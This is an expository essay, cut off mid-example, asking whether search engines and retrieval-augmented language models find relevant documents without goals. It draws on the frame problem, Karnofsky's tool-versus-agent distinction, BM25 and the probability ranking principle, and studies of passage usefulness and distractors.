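# Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Agentic Search as Tests of Relevance Without Goals

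## What would it mean to find what is relevant without having a goal?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program fetches documents related to the user's question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. (A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece.) In agentic search, the model also decides when to search, what to search for and when to answer. The "deep research" products of the large AI companies work this way, running many searches and returning a report with sources.

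All these systems pick a few documents out of a very large number, and their users often find the picks useful. This bears on a disagreement in philosophy and cognitive science. Some hold that a system can find what matters to a question without wanting anything, an ability called goal-free relevance here. Others hold that things can be relevant only to a being with goals. An ordinary search engine is weaker evidence for the first view than it seems, because "relevant" and "goal" each have several meanings.

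### Relevant to what?

Suppose someone has eaten a wild mushroom, starts to feel ill, and searches for "brown mushroom white gills". A page on how to photograph gills matches those words well. A page on the symptoms of mushroom poisoning may contain only one of them, but it is the page this person should read. Information scientists use the term "information need" for what a person lacks and is trying to find out, and the query is only a rough sign of that need.

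Calling something "relevant" is incomplete until one says what it is relevant to. Tefko Saracevic (2007), reviewing thirty years of research on relevance, observed that this "to" is always involved, even when nobody states it. He analysed relevance as a relation between a thing, such as a document, and a context, such as a need, task or problem. The two are connected through a property, such as being on the same topic or being useful, and often there is also a measure of how strong the connection is. Whether a given document is relevant can change with the context or the property. For the poisoned person, for example, the page on photographing gills is on topic but of no use.

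Precision and recall, the usual measures of search systems, have the same structure. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the system returned. Both compare the system's selection with the judgment of a user or a stand-in for the user. Saracevic accordingly distinguished systems' relevance from human relevance, and regarded relevance itself as a human notion. One can accept the distinction without accepting that relevance is a human notion. High precision and recall show that a machine's selection agrees with a person's, but they don't show what the machine needs to achieve that agreement.

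### The frame problem

The difficulty of picking out what matters is known in artificial intelligence as the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised it in 1969 as the narrow question of how to describe, in logic, what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Murray Shanahan gives an example in *The Frame Problem*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He uses one formula for painting, which gives an object a new colour, and another for moving, which gives it a new position. If someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, a program using classical logic can conclude that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither formula rules out that moving an object changes its colour.

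The obvious fix is to add "frame axioms" stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position. With M kinds of action and N properties, this takes almost M × N axioms, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000. It would be better to have a default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule because adding a premise never removes an earlier conclusion. The default conclusion that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, for instance, must be withdrawn if the object is moved into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, and Shanahan judges that these have "more-or-less solved" the narrow problem.

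Philosophers took up a broader problem under the same name. Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), presented it through three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. R1 pulls out the wagon holding the battery, and the bomb comes out too because it is on the same wagon. R1 had the bomb's position in its memory but did not deduce that moving the wagon would move the bomb. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started on a proof about the turning of the wheels, when the bomb explodes. Their last model, R2D1, labels every implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the latter. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of those to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

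R2D1 fails because it can only learn that an implication is irrelevant by examining it. Dennett wanted "a system that genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and works with a well-chosen portion of it, selected without going through everything. More knowledge does not help. Dennett imagines R1D1 with perfect probabilities for every effect of its actions, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot still has to find the one number that matters. Adding rules about relevance does not help a purely deductive system either. Marvin Minsky, whom Dennett quotes, pointed out that such a system would still derive all the unwanted theorems, along with statements about their irrelevance.

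Researchers disagree about whether the general problem of relevance should be called the "frame problem". McCarthy, in notes headed *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), wanted to keep that name for the narrow question, which he already thought essentially solved, and to find another for the general one. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, went further and called the philosophers' wider objections to computational models of mind "merely superficially related" to the original problem. They may well be right about the history, but the broad problem is the one that matters for search. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, usefully defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" think and act with a context-dependent sensitivity to relevance.

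Most of the difficulty comes from context. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that someone can now fill the cup. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf that the cup was covering matters instead. Even with a list of what is relevant in each context, the robot would have to recognise which context it is in, and it can only do that using features it has already picked out as relevant. Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, saw an infinite regress in this.

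Shanahan, who sets out both the cup example and the regress, also considers whether search engines solve the problem. Given the words "banana" and "mandolin", a search engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page, among billions, that contains both. That refutes the idea that a process must confine itself to a small store of information in order to be fast. But it doesn't show how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins are relevant to its task, because a person supplied the two words. The difference between searching for given words and working out which words are relevant will also matter for systems that write their own queries.

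The older problems have not entirely disappeared with current language models. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of how language models reason about actions, reports that they sometimes lose track of the state of objects or miss an indirect effect. In one case, a model noted that one block was clear but missed that another was too. The study connects these errors with the frame problem and its relatives. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests models on the frame problem directly, with a written prompt. Such tests are more informative about reasoning than about the broad problem, because whoever writes a puzzle has already left out nearly everything irrelevant to it, which no one has done for a search of the open web.

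### Two claims about wanting

The case for relevance without wants has a clear statement in Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, which in his view had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both, as he described them, first calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then carries the action out. A tool displays the result, with its reasons, and leaves the user to do something about it or not. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best, and he named Google Search among the programs that work in essentially the same way. Such a program may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but to describe it as "wanting"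 something is, in his words, "a category error". He expected the same to be possible for far more capable systems. (The writer Gwern replied, in a passage that *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* quotes, that tools would prove less intelligent and less valuable than agents.)

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite view. It equates the frame problem, in its most general form, with the problem of relevance, and holds that only living things can solve it. On this view, a feature of a situation is relevant to an organism because it helps or hinders the organism's goals. Someone for whom nothing is good or bad therefore "cannot realize what is relevant for you", where "you" is the reader. Algorithms do have purposes, the paper argues, but other people impose them from outside, whereas an organism sets its own because it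 must keep itself going or die. Programs operate in a "small world" that somebody has already formalised for them, so they never face the problem of relevance.

### Three senses of "goal"

These two positions contradict each other only if "goal" means the same thing in both, and the word has at least three meanings here. The poisoned mushroom-eater can illustrate all of them.

The weakest is a ranking criterion, the score a system uses to order documents for one query. If the search box sorts pages by how many of the four typed words they contain, that count is its ranking criterion, and it affects only that list.

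A task goal is an end that stays fixed over several steps while the system takes up and drops intermediate aims to reach it. Suppose the mushroom-eater asks a research program whether to go to hospital. The program has to identify the species, then look up its poison, then look up how soon that poison causes symptoms. If its first identification is wrong, it should abandon the search for that poison but keep the original question. Someone other than the system may set the goal, as the mushroom-eater does here.

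In the strongest sense, a system has a goal when it has a concern of its own, meaning an end that matters to it because things can go well or badly for it. The mushroom-eater who typed the query has such a concern, because they may die if the search fails, while nothing comparable happens to the search engine.

Distinguishing these senses of "goal" removes much of the conflict. Karnofsky grants the search engine a ranking criterion, since his tools work by scoring options, but denies that it has any "overarching" want. Jaeger and colleagues say that relevance requires a concern of the system's own, and they would agree that Google Search has none. Both can be right, because the results are relevant to the user, by a score that the engine computes, while nothing is relevant to the engine itself. The two extreme senses leave little to argue over. If a ranking criterion counts as a goal, goal-free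 relevance is impossible, because a system without one could only return documents at random. If only a concern of the system's own counts as a goal, and relevance to the user is enough, then any decent search engine already achieves goal-free relevance.

Writers still disagree about how far a system without concerns of its own can go. Jaeger and colleagues allow that a program can imitate finding what is relevant, but they expect it to depend on a frame that somebody else has supplied. Karnofsky saw no such limit and thought that a general intelligence could run as a tool. Their statements leave the middle sense of a goal, the task goal, least settled. Karnofsky's tool takes its data set D as given, perhaps with a few safe, predetermined ways of fetching more. Beyond that, it reports what further data it would collect and why, though he thought that designers could relax this requirement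 gradually, with experience. A search agent routinely collects its own data, and what it collects affects where it looks next.

### The parts of a search system

To see where a standard of relevance might enter, one needs a rough idea of the components. The retriever searches a collection and returns a short list of documents. Many retrievers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent pieces of text. A trained model computes them so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. The retriever embeds the query too and looks for the documents with the closest vectors. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. For a query at (1, 2), a document at (2, 4) points in the same direction and scores 1, while a document at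 (2, −1) scores 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and nobody chose what each one means.

The documents on the short list then go into the model's context window, the limited amount of text that a language model can take in at one time. That limit makes selection unavoidable, and selection gives the model something like what Dennett asked for, a small portion of the available information and no need to look at the rest. The quality of that portion depends on whatever selected it. Within the window, the model makes a further selection by using a mechanism called self-attention to weigh the pieces of text against one another. *An Overview and Discussion on Using Large Language Models for Implementation Generation* (2025) says self-attention excels at "identifying relevant tokens in a sequence" (tokens are words or parts of words) but does not by itself encode hierarchical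 structure or strict logical constraints. "Relevant" here means only, roughly, that one word helps to predict another.

In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the system tries something, a person or a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers can reward a search agent just for reaching correct answers. The agent then searches more often in the ways that led to correct answers, even though no one has written a rule for what makes a good query.

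### The questions for each design

The test for a search system is to ask what selects the documents, what shapes any further query, and what ends the search, and then where the standard for each comes from. It may come from the user, who has the information need, or from the designers, who wrote the scoring formula or limited the number of searches. It may also come from training, which counts as a separate source because the designers of, for example, a search agent that learns from reward choose what to reward but not the habits that result. Finally, it may come from the system itself. For that, the system would have to hold or revise the standard for the sake of some end that the user, the designers and training had not supplied. Computing the standard internally would not be enough, since a pocket calculator also computes internally.

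Dennett's robot R2D1 is a convenient test case, with implications in place of documents. It selects implications using a labelling method that its designers installed, relative to a project they also chose. Nothing in the story determines which implication the robot considers next, so it wanders from one to another. It also has no rule for when to stop, so it continues until the bomb goes off.

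## Did single-query search ever do without goals?

A classic search engine takes a few words, scores the documents that contain them, and lists those documents in order of score. It carries nothing over to the next query. If any search system can find what is relevant without a goal, this kind should. Karnofsky's example of a tool, Google Search, is a much more elaborate descendant of it.

### How an engine turns words into a ranking

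One of the most successful scoring formulas is BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive from a theory of relevance. A document scores higher if it contains a query word often, though each repetition adds less than the one before. Rare words get more weight, because a word that few documents contain does more to separate those documents from the rest. The formula also discounts the counts in long documents, whose authors may simply have used more words to say the same thing. For each word of the query, the engine computes

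tf / (k₁ × (1 − b + b × dl/avdl) + tf) × log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

and the document's score is the sum of the results. Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, dl is the document's length and avdl is the average length. N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The designers choose k₁, which controls how soon repetition stops counting, and b, which controls how much length matters.

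Suppose the mushroom-eater types just "mushroom gills" into an engine that covers a million pages, of which 10,000 contain "mushroom" and 1,000 contain "gills". Using natural logarithms, the rarity factor is 4.60 for "mushroom" and 6.91 for "gills". Let k₁ be 2 and b be 0.5, a common combination, and let both pages below have average length. The first part of the formula is then tf / (2 + tf).

| Page | "mushroom" | "gills" | Score |
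|---|---|---|---|
| How to photograph gills | 2 times: 0.5 × 4.60 = 2.30 | 6 times: 0.75 × 6.91 = 5.18 | 7.48 |
| Symptoms of mushroom poisoning | 18 times: 0.9 × 4.60 = 4.14 | absent: 0 | 4.14 |

The photography page scores much higher. Repeating "mushroom" a thousand times would not put the other page ahead, because the fraction always stays below 1, so the word can never contribute more than 4.60. Length matters less here, since the photography page would still score 6.44 if it were twice the average length with the same counts.

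A nature photographer who typed the same two words would get the same list in the same order, and would find it useful. The formula has no term for the person searching or for what they mean to do with the answer.

Purposes do enter when engineers tune the formula. Robertson and Zaragoza point out that their theory gives no guidance on k₁ and b. Engineers set them by experiment, using queries for which people have already judged the documents, and the best settings depend on what those people were looking for. One extension, BM25F, gives separate weights to words in a page's title, in its body and in the text of links that point to it. Researchers tuned this same formula for two of the tasks in a 2003 series of web-search tests. A title word ended up with 38.4 times the weight of a body word for finding good pages on a topic, and 13.5 times for finding one particular page that the searcher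 had in mind.

### The costs behind the ranking

Robertson and Zaragoza define relevance as relevance to the information need, "as judged by the user", and BM25 roughly orders documents by their probability of being relevant in this sense. The derivation rewrites that probability as odds. It then assumes that query words occur independently among the relevant documents, and likewise among the irrelevant ones, and that words outside the query carry no information. The result is a sum with one weight per query word. When nobody has judged any documents, the derivation assumes that half the relevant documents contain the word and uses the whole collection to estimate how often the word appears in irrelevant documents. These two estimates produce the rarity factor in the formula.

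The probability ranking principle is the reason for ordering documents this way. It states that a system does as well as its data allow if it ranks documents by their probability of relevance, highest first. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* ("IR" is information retrieval), showed that this is true under certain assumptions and fails without them. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) calls the principle by far the most common way of computing a ranking.

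The justification comes from decision theory. Suppose that showing a useless document causes a loss of a, mostly in wasted time, and that withholding a useful one causes a loss of b. If a document is relevant with probability p, the expected loss is a(1 − p) from showing it and bp from withholding it. Showing it therefore has the lower expected loss when a(1 − p) < bp, or equivalently when p > a/(a + b). With a = 1 and b = 4, the engine should show any document whose probability of relevance exceeds 0.2.

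The numbers a and b represent the inquirer's preferences. For the photographer, a missed page may be no worse than a wasted click, so a = b and the threshold is 0.5. For the person who may be dying, b could be 99 times a, which lowers the threshold to 0.01. A page with a 0.1 probability of relevance would then belong on the second person's list but not on the photographer's, and studying the page alone could not determine this. *When is the probability ranking principle suboptimal?* (1992) cites a proof by Gordon and Lenk that the principle maximises expected utility, where the utility is the inquirer's.

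A defender of goal-free relevance can reasonably reply that the costs decide where the list should end but need not affect its order. In *The PRP with retrieval costs*, a page of an online textbook hosted at Stanford, the next document to retrieve is the one with the lowest value of a × (1 − p) − b × p. That expression equals a − (a + b)p, so the document with the highest p always comes next, whatever a and b are. An engine can therefore rank well for both patient and impatient people without information about their patience.

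The reply depends on every document having the same costs, but these often differ. Suppose a page that helps to identify the mushroom has a 0.6 chance of being relevant and would cost 4 to miss, while a page on emergency treatment has a 0.3 chance and would cost 40 to miss. With a = 1, the rule gives −2.0 for the identification page and −11.3 for the treatment page, so the treatment page should come first although it is half as likely to be relevant. *Ranking in Principle* (Robertson and Belkin, 1978) describes a similar problem when documents are relevant to different degrees, because ordering them by degree gives a different list from ordering them by probability. It concludes that neither order is adequate alone, that no single principle could replace the two, and that the only general solution would be to explore the effect of every possible ranking on the user.

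The BM25 formula also doesn't produce the probability that the principle uses, because several steps of its derivation drop quantities that don't affect the order. Robertson and Zaragoza say that the final score is hard to turn back into a probability. The poisoning page's score of 4.14 is therefore not enough to determine whether the page passes a threshold of 0.2. In practice, the engine prints a long list, and the reader decides how far down to go.

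### One query, several needs

Robertson's 1977 paper credits the information scientist William Cooper with a counterexample to the principle, which *Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents* (2013) retells. In it, 150 people enter the same query. Any one of documents 1 to 9 would satisfy 100 of them, while the other 50 want document 10. Each of the first nine documents therefore has a 2/3 chance of being relevant to a person picked at random from the 150, and document 10 has a 1/3 chance. The principle puts document 10 last, so 50 people have to go through nine useless documents to reach it.

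Moving document 10 up to second place is plainly better. The larger group still finds what it wants at the top, and the smaller group now passes over one useless document instead of nine. The average number of useless documents people see before a good one falls from three under the principle to one third.

According to Robertson, the problem is that the principle considers each document separately. Before anyone reads the list, document 2 is more likely to be useful than document 10. But a person who has read document 1 and is still searching almost certainly belongs to the smaller group, for whom document 2 is useless.

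Whether this counts as a failure depends on the measure of success. If the results page has room for nine documents, the principle's list contains an average of 6 relevant documents per person and the revised list 5.67, so the principle wins on that measure, as it mathematically must. If success means that a person finds at least one relevant document, the principle's list serves 100 people and the revised list serves all 150. Carterette's *System Effectiveness, User Models, and User Utility* sorts the common measures into four families, each based on a different notion of what makes a system useful. Someone has to choose among them, and the engine's ranking criterion depends on that choice.

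Robertson and Zaragoza defend the principle for an individual with a single need. They say counterexamples like Cooper's use probabilities over a population of users. Their defence is fair mathematically, but it doesn't help a search engine that receives only the words and can't tell which of the 150 people typed them. In *Ambiguous requests*, Spärck-Jones, Robertson and Sanderson (2007) similarly conceded that their field's experiments had assumed each request represents one information need, and that experience with search engines had shown this to be far from true. *Dynamic Information Retrieval* (2016) works through a case with two classes of user, some of whom want pages on the Apple logo, and finds that either the principle's order or a mixed one can give the shorter expected search, depending on the probabilities.

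### Whose judgment makes a document relevant?

To compare rankings, engineers need somebody to judge which documents are relevant. The usual method goes back to tests that Cyril Cleverdon ran in the 1960s at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England. Experimenters fix a collection of documents and a set of written requests, and assessors mark which documents are relevant to each request. The experimenters can then run the same requests on any engine and use the marks to calculate its precision and recall. They can test new engines without recruiting new searchers.

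The drawback of this convenience is that the marks stay the same whoever is searching. Assessors generally judge whether a document is on the same topic as the request. This gives some support to goal-free relevance, since an assessor with no interest in mushrooms can tell that a page is about them. Even so, the organisers found it useful to supply a purpose. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a large series of such tests that the US standards agency NIST started in 1992, has told its assessors to imagine writing a report on the topic and to mark a document as relevant if they would use it in the report. Assessors following this instruction judge a page by its use to an imaginary report-writer, whether the searcher is the photographer or the poisoned person.

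Cooper objected to the emphasis on topic, arguing in the early 1970s that a search system should be judged by its usefulness to its users and that a document's topic is only a clue to its usefulness. A page can be exactly on topic and still be worthless to a reader who already knows everything in it. Patrick Wilson went further in 1973 with what he called situational relevance. On his account, information is relevant to a person if it bears on questions that concern them, given their situation as they see it and what they already know. A document could not be relevant in this sense to someone who had no concerns. But the person who finds the document need not share the concern, since a librarian can look up poisons for a patron without being personally concerned about them.

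Saracevic's review distinguishes several kinds of human relevance that these arguments tend to treat as one. A document may be on the right subject, suit what a person already knows and can understand, help with their task or decision, or fit their motives and feelings. A toxicology paper on the right species has the right subject and could help someone decide whether to go to hospital, but a frightened reader without medical training may get nothing from it. BM25 matches words, and Cranfield-style tests check those matches mainly against subject, so both leave out the kinds of relevance that depend most on a person's goals.

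### The searcher's share of the work

The person at the keyboard made up for much of this. Nicholas Belkin's account of information needs begins with people who cannot yet say what they lack. As Dammu (2026) summarises it in *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, a need arises when someone's state of knowledge is "anomalous" with respect to a goal or problem, and their request expresses that unstable state imperfectly. Someone who types "mushroom gills" probably lacks better words, such as the name of the mushroom or its poison.

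In 1989, Marcia Bates described how people search and called it "berrypicking", because useful information is scattered like berries on bushes and people gather it a little at a time. They follow a footnote, look through the other articles in a journal, or try a term they have just found. Both their query and their need change as they go. In Dammu's account, searchers learn along the way which terms to use, which sources to trust and which of their assumptions were wrong.

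A few results down the list for "mushroom gills", the mushroom-eater might find an identification page that mentions the deadly dapperling, a small brown mushroom with white gills. They search for that name and read that its poison takes hours to cause symptoms. Their question changes from what they ate to whether it is too late for treatment, so they search for the number of a poison centre, ring it, and stop searching. The engine has ranked pages three times by the same formula, each time independently of the other searches. The person wrote each query, judged each list and decided when to stop. Throughout, they judged everything by whether it helped them find out if they were in danger.

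An old technique called relevance feedback involves the engine slightly more in this process. The searcher marks a few results as relevant, and the engine looks for words that occur in many of the marked documents but are fairly rare in the collection. It adds perhaps ten of them to the query and searches again. If the mushroom-eater marks four pages on poisoning, the engine may well add "vomiting", a word they hadn't thought of. The engine chooses the word, but it still uses the searcher's standard, which comes from the four pages they marked.

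### What clicks add

Large web engines receive some queries thousands of times and can record which results people click. Robertson and Zaragoza observe that such records look a little like relevance feedback from a whole population. They also describe a precedent from 1960, when Maron and Kuhns, who proposed the first probabilistic model of retrieval, imagined a librarian deciding which subject headings to give a book. For each heading, the librarian estimates the probability that a person who looks there would want the book. An engine can make a similar estimate by counting clicks.

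Click counts can mislead because people tend to click on whatever is near the top. In 2002 Thorsten Joachims proposed a way to reduce this problem. If someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, the training procedure treats the third as better than those two for that query, and it adjusts the scoring formula to agree with many such comparisons. The method needs no assessor or designer to say what makes a page good. The standard comes instead from the choices of earlier searchers, each of whom had their own purpose.

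But those are the purposes of the majority. If 900 of every 1,000 people who type "mushroom gills" are photographers, their clicks will keep the photography page at the top, and the minority who have been poisoned will be in the same position as Cooper's 50. A click is also weak evidence of usefulness, because people click before they have read the page. *Click Efficiency* (2011) notes that click records measure the *perceived* relevance of the short extracts on the results page. It also shows that accounting for the chance that a result makes the searcher give up can change the best order, even when perceived and actual relevance coincide. The paper covers documents and advertisements in a single scheme that includes the utility of each item, which is the probability of relevance for documents and which a designer can set to revenue for advertisements.

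### Goals or planning?

A single-query search engine has a ranking criterion but no task goal, and it stops once it has produced its list. But people's goals still shaped the search: the searcher had one, the designers tuned the formula to the goals they expected searchers to have, and clicks added information about the goals of earlier users. The engine could work without planning because a person did the planning. Its success is therefore good evidence that one step of selection can rely on standards supplied by people, but poor evidence that a whole search can succeed without a goal to guide it, since a person with a goal was always involved.

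In "blind" feedback, a variant of relevance feedback, a classic engine writes its own second query without anyone marking results. It treats the top five or ten results as if a searcher had marked them relevant, adds words from them to the query and searches again. Robertson and Zaragoza report that this can improve results on average but tends to fail on some queries, particularly difficult ones where the first results are poor. With "mushroom gills", the top results might be about photography, and the second query would then gain words such as "lens" and "aperture". The engine can't catch this mistake, which the mushroom-eater would notice, because it has only the first results to guide the second search.

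## What decides which documents a language model reads when it searches once?

In retrieval-augmented generation, search results go to a language model, and the user may see only the model's answer, in which case they can't skip useless results as they could in a list. The simplest version of this is one-shot retrieval, in which the system fetches documents once, using the user's question as the query, before the model answers.

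"Where did the architect of the Sydney Opera House study?" is a multi-hop question, meaning that answering it requires first finding another fact, in this case the architect's name. The architect was Jørn Utzon, who studied at the Royal Danish Academy of Fine Arts in Copenhagen.

### The 2020 system

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words each, and a model called the document encoder turned each passage into a vector. A second model, the query encoder, turns each question into a vector. A passage's score is the sum of the products of the matching entries in its vector and the question's. The system takes the k passages with the highest scores, and a small language model called BART reads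 the question with each of them in turn.

In the main version of the system, the probability of an answer is

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where x is the question, y is a possible answer, z is a passage, and the sum runs over the k passages. The retrieval probability p(z | x) is the weight that the retriever gives to a passage. It is proportional to e raised to the power of the passage's score, so a passage that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight. The last term, p(y | x, z), is the probability that BART gives to the answer after reading that passage. BART writes one token at a time, so this term is a product of the probabilities of the successive tokens, each depending on the question, the passage and the tokens already written.

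Suppose k is 3 and the system retrieves these passages for the question about the architect. The numbers are invented.

| Passage | Retrieval probability | Probability of "Copenhagen" after reading it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of the building | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| Visitor's guide to the building | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Short life of Utzon, naming both the building and his school | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

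The total probability of "Copenhagen" is 0.165. The life of Utzon contributes more than half of it, even though the retriever ranked it last.

### What the training rewarded

Lewis and colleagues trained the system on pairs of questions and answers, without marking which passages it should fetch. Training adjusted the query encoder and BART together to make the right answers more likely.

The formula's slope with respect to a passage's score shows that training raises the score if the passage makes the right answer more probable than the weighted average does, and lowers it if the passage makes the answer less probable. In the example, the average is 0.165. The history of the building is on topic, but it gives "Copenhagen" a probability of only 0.10, so training lowers its score. The life of Utzon contributes 0.090 of the 0.165, or 55%, but its retrieval probability is only 10%. Training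 raises its score in proportion to the gap between those two percentages. BM25 would give the history a higher score for repeating the question's words, but this training shifts the ranking criterion from shared words or topic towards usefulness for producing an answer.

Lewis and colleagues began this training with encoders from DPR, an earlier retriever that had already been trained to find passages containing the answers to trivia questions and Google queries. They left the document encoder unchanged because changing it would have meant recomputing 21 million vectors, so the training could only move the questions relative to the passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the main version gave exactly the right answer 31.8% of the time with BM25 as its retriever, 41.2% with DPR left unchanged, and 44.0% with the query encoder trained on answers. Most of the improvement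 over BM25 therefore came from using DPR rather than from the further training.

A fact-checking test is better evidence that a system can learn to choose relevant passages without being shown which ones to choose. Each claim in the training data was labelled only as supported, refuted or left unsettled by Wikipedia. In 71% of cases, the top passage still came from an article that human annotators had marked as evidence, and in 90% the top ten included such an article. The system again benefited from starting with DPR, but it was not trained on the annotators' choices of articles for these claims.

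The designers also chose the collection, which can greatly affect the system's accuracy. Lewis and colleagues asked the system about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. Using the 2016 Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly but only 4% of the 2018 ones. Switching to the 2018 version raised its accuracy on the 2018 leaders to 68%, with no further training.

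The researchers also chose k, the number of passages the system reads. They trained with 5 or 10 passages and set the number for testing by trying different values on a separate set of questions. The system reads k passages whether the first one answers the question or none does, so it never decides when to stop.

### Usefulness to a model

Cooper distinguished a page's topic from its usefulness to the person searching. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third standard, usefulness to a language model, defined as how much the retrieved text improves the model's output. This usefulness is often easier to measure than usefulness to a person, because researchers can check the model's answers.

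Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turn this into a formula for a single passage d, a model L and a question q:

u = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

Acc is 1 if the model's response contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and ∅ means that the model reads no passage. A passage is useful to the model if u is positive. A passage that any person would call relevant is not useful by this measure if the model already answers correctly without it, or if the model reads it and still gets the answer wrong.

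Both happen often. The study tested four models, three of them from the Qwen3 family, on questions for which human annotators had already picked good passages. On Natural Questions and a set of Bing search queries, only about half of the human-chosen passages were useful to a given model. The useful ones tended to have lower perplexity, which means the model could predict their wording more easily. This fits the idea that some of the others were hard for it to use.

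For two of the models, the percentages of correct answers on Natural Questions were as follows.

| What the model read | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.2 | 34.5 |
| Top 20 retrieved passages | 58.1 | 64.1 |
| Those 20 plus the human-chosen passages | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| Human-chosen passages only | 70.5 | 73.6 |
| Passages useful to that model, from the combined pool | 80.3 | 82.2 |

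The last row shows what perfect selection might achieve. The researchers picked those passages by checking which ones led the model to the known answer, so high accuracy is partly built in, and no working system could select passages this way. The comparison between models is more informative. Each model did best with the passages useful to itself, second best with the passages people chose, and worst with passages useful to a different model. Human judgment of relevance is therefore a good general guide, though not the best one for any particular model.

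The study tried several ways of having models select passages without knowing the answer, and each model answered best from passages selected by a stronger model rather than by itself. So "useful to the model" describes a measurable effect on its answers. It doesn't imply that the model has any special insight into what it needs, let alone that it needs anything in the way a poisoned person needs a doctor.

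This leaves search engineers without a theory of what to aim for. Zhai (2025), in *Information Retrieval for Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that the probability ranking principle assumes a person reads the results in order. An AI system does not have to read that way, and Zhai thinks it is still unclear what the ideal result for one would be. He suggests changing the retriever and checking whether the system does its task better. Relevance is then judged by performance on the task, and in all the tests above, people set the task and wrote the answers.

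### When a near miss does harm

A useless result wastes a little of a person's time, but it can keep a model from answering correctly, because later systems usually put all the passages into a single prompt, where each can affect how the model uses the others.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, tested this with 10,000 questions from Natural Questions. To a passage known to contain the answer, they added "distractors", passages that the retriever scored highly but that did not contain the answer. If someone asks about the colour of Napoleon's horse, a passage on the colour of his wife's horse is a distractor. Llama 2, a language model from 2023, answered 56% of the questions correctly from the right passage alone. Adding one distractor reduced this to 43%. Adding eighteen reduced it to 38% when the right passage was next to the question, and to 18% when it was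 in the middle of the distractors. The team also tried a retriever trained to tell right passages from similar wrong ones, and its distractors reduced accuracy just as much.

Their most surprising result was that random passages could help. In a more realistic test, adding random passages to those a retriever had fetched raised accuracy by up to 35% in relative terms. If irrelevant text really improved answers, usefulness to a model would have little to do with relevance in any ordinary sense.

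That result has not held up well. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it under the original conditions, which asked for at most five tokens and cut every response off after fifteen. Many of the wrong answers were truncated responses or refusals, and some of these failures became rarer when random passages were present. The paper then tested Llama 2 and four newer models with their normal chat formats, a 100-token limit and no restrictive instructions. With the right passage alone, the models scored between 81% and 87%, and adding fourteen random passages lowered every score by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Under a second wording of the instructions, the random passages still raised one model's score by about two points.

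Mazuryk and colleagues also reproduced the harm from distractors, but only under the original conditions and with two older models, so its true size is uncertain. Llama 2's score with the right passage alone rose from about 60% to 81% when the conditions improved, and the effect of a distractor may have changed too. Distractors still seem to reduce newer models' accuracy. In the table above, adding 20 retrieved passages to the human-chosen ones lowered Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 70.5% to 61.2% and Qwen3-32B's from 73.6% to 67.4%. But on a set of trivia questions, they changed accuracy by only about a point in either direction.

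### Finding Utzon's school with one search

One-shot retrieval handles the question about the architect well if a single passage states both facts, as the short biography of Utzon does. Suppose instead that the two facts appear only in separate passages, one stating that Utzon designed the Opera House and the other that he studied in Copenhagen.

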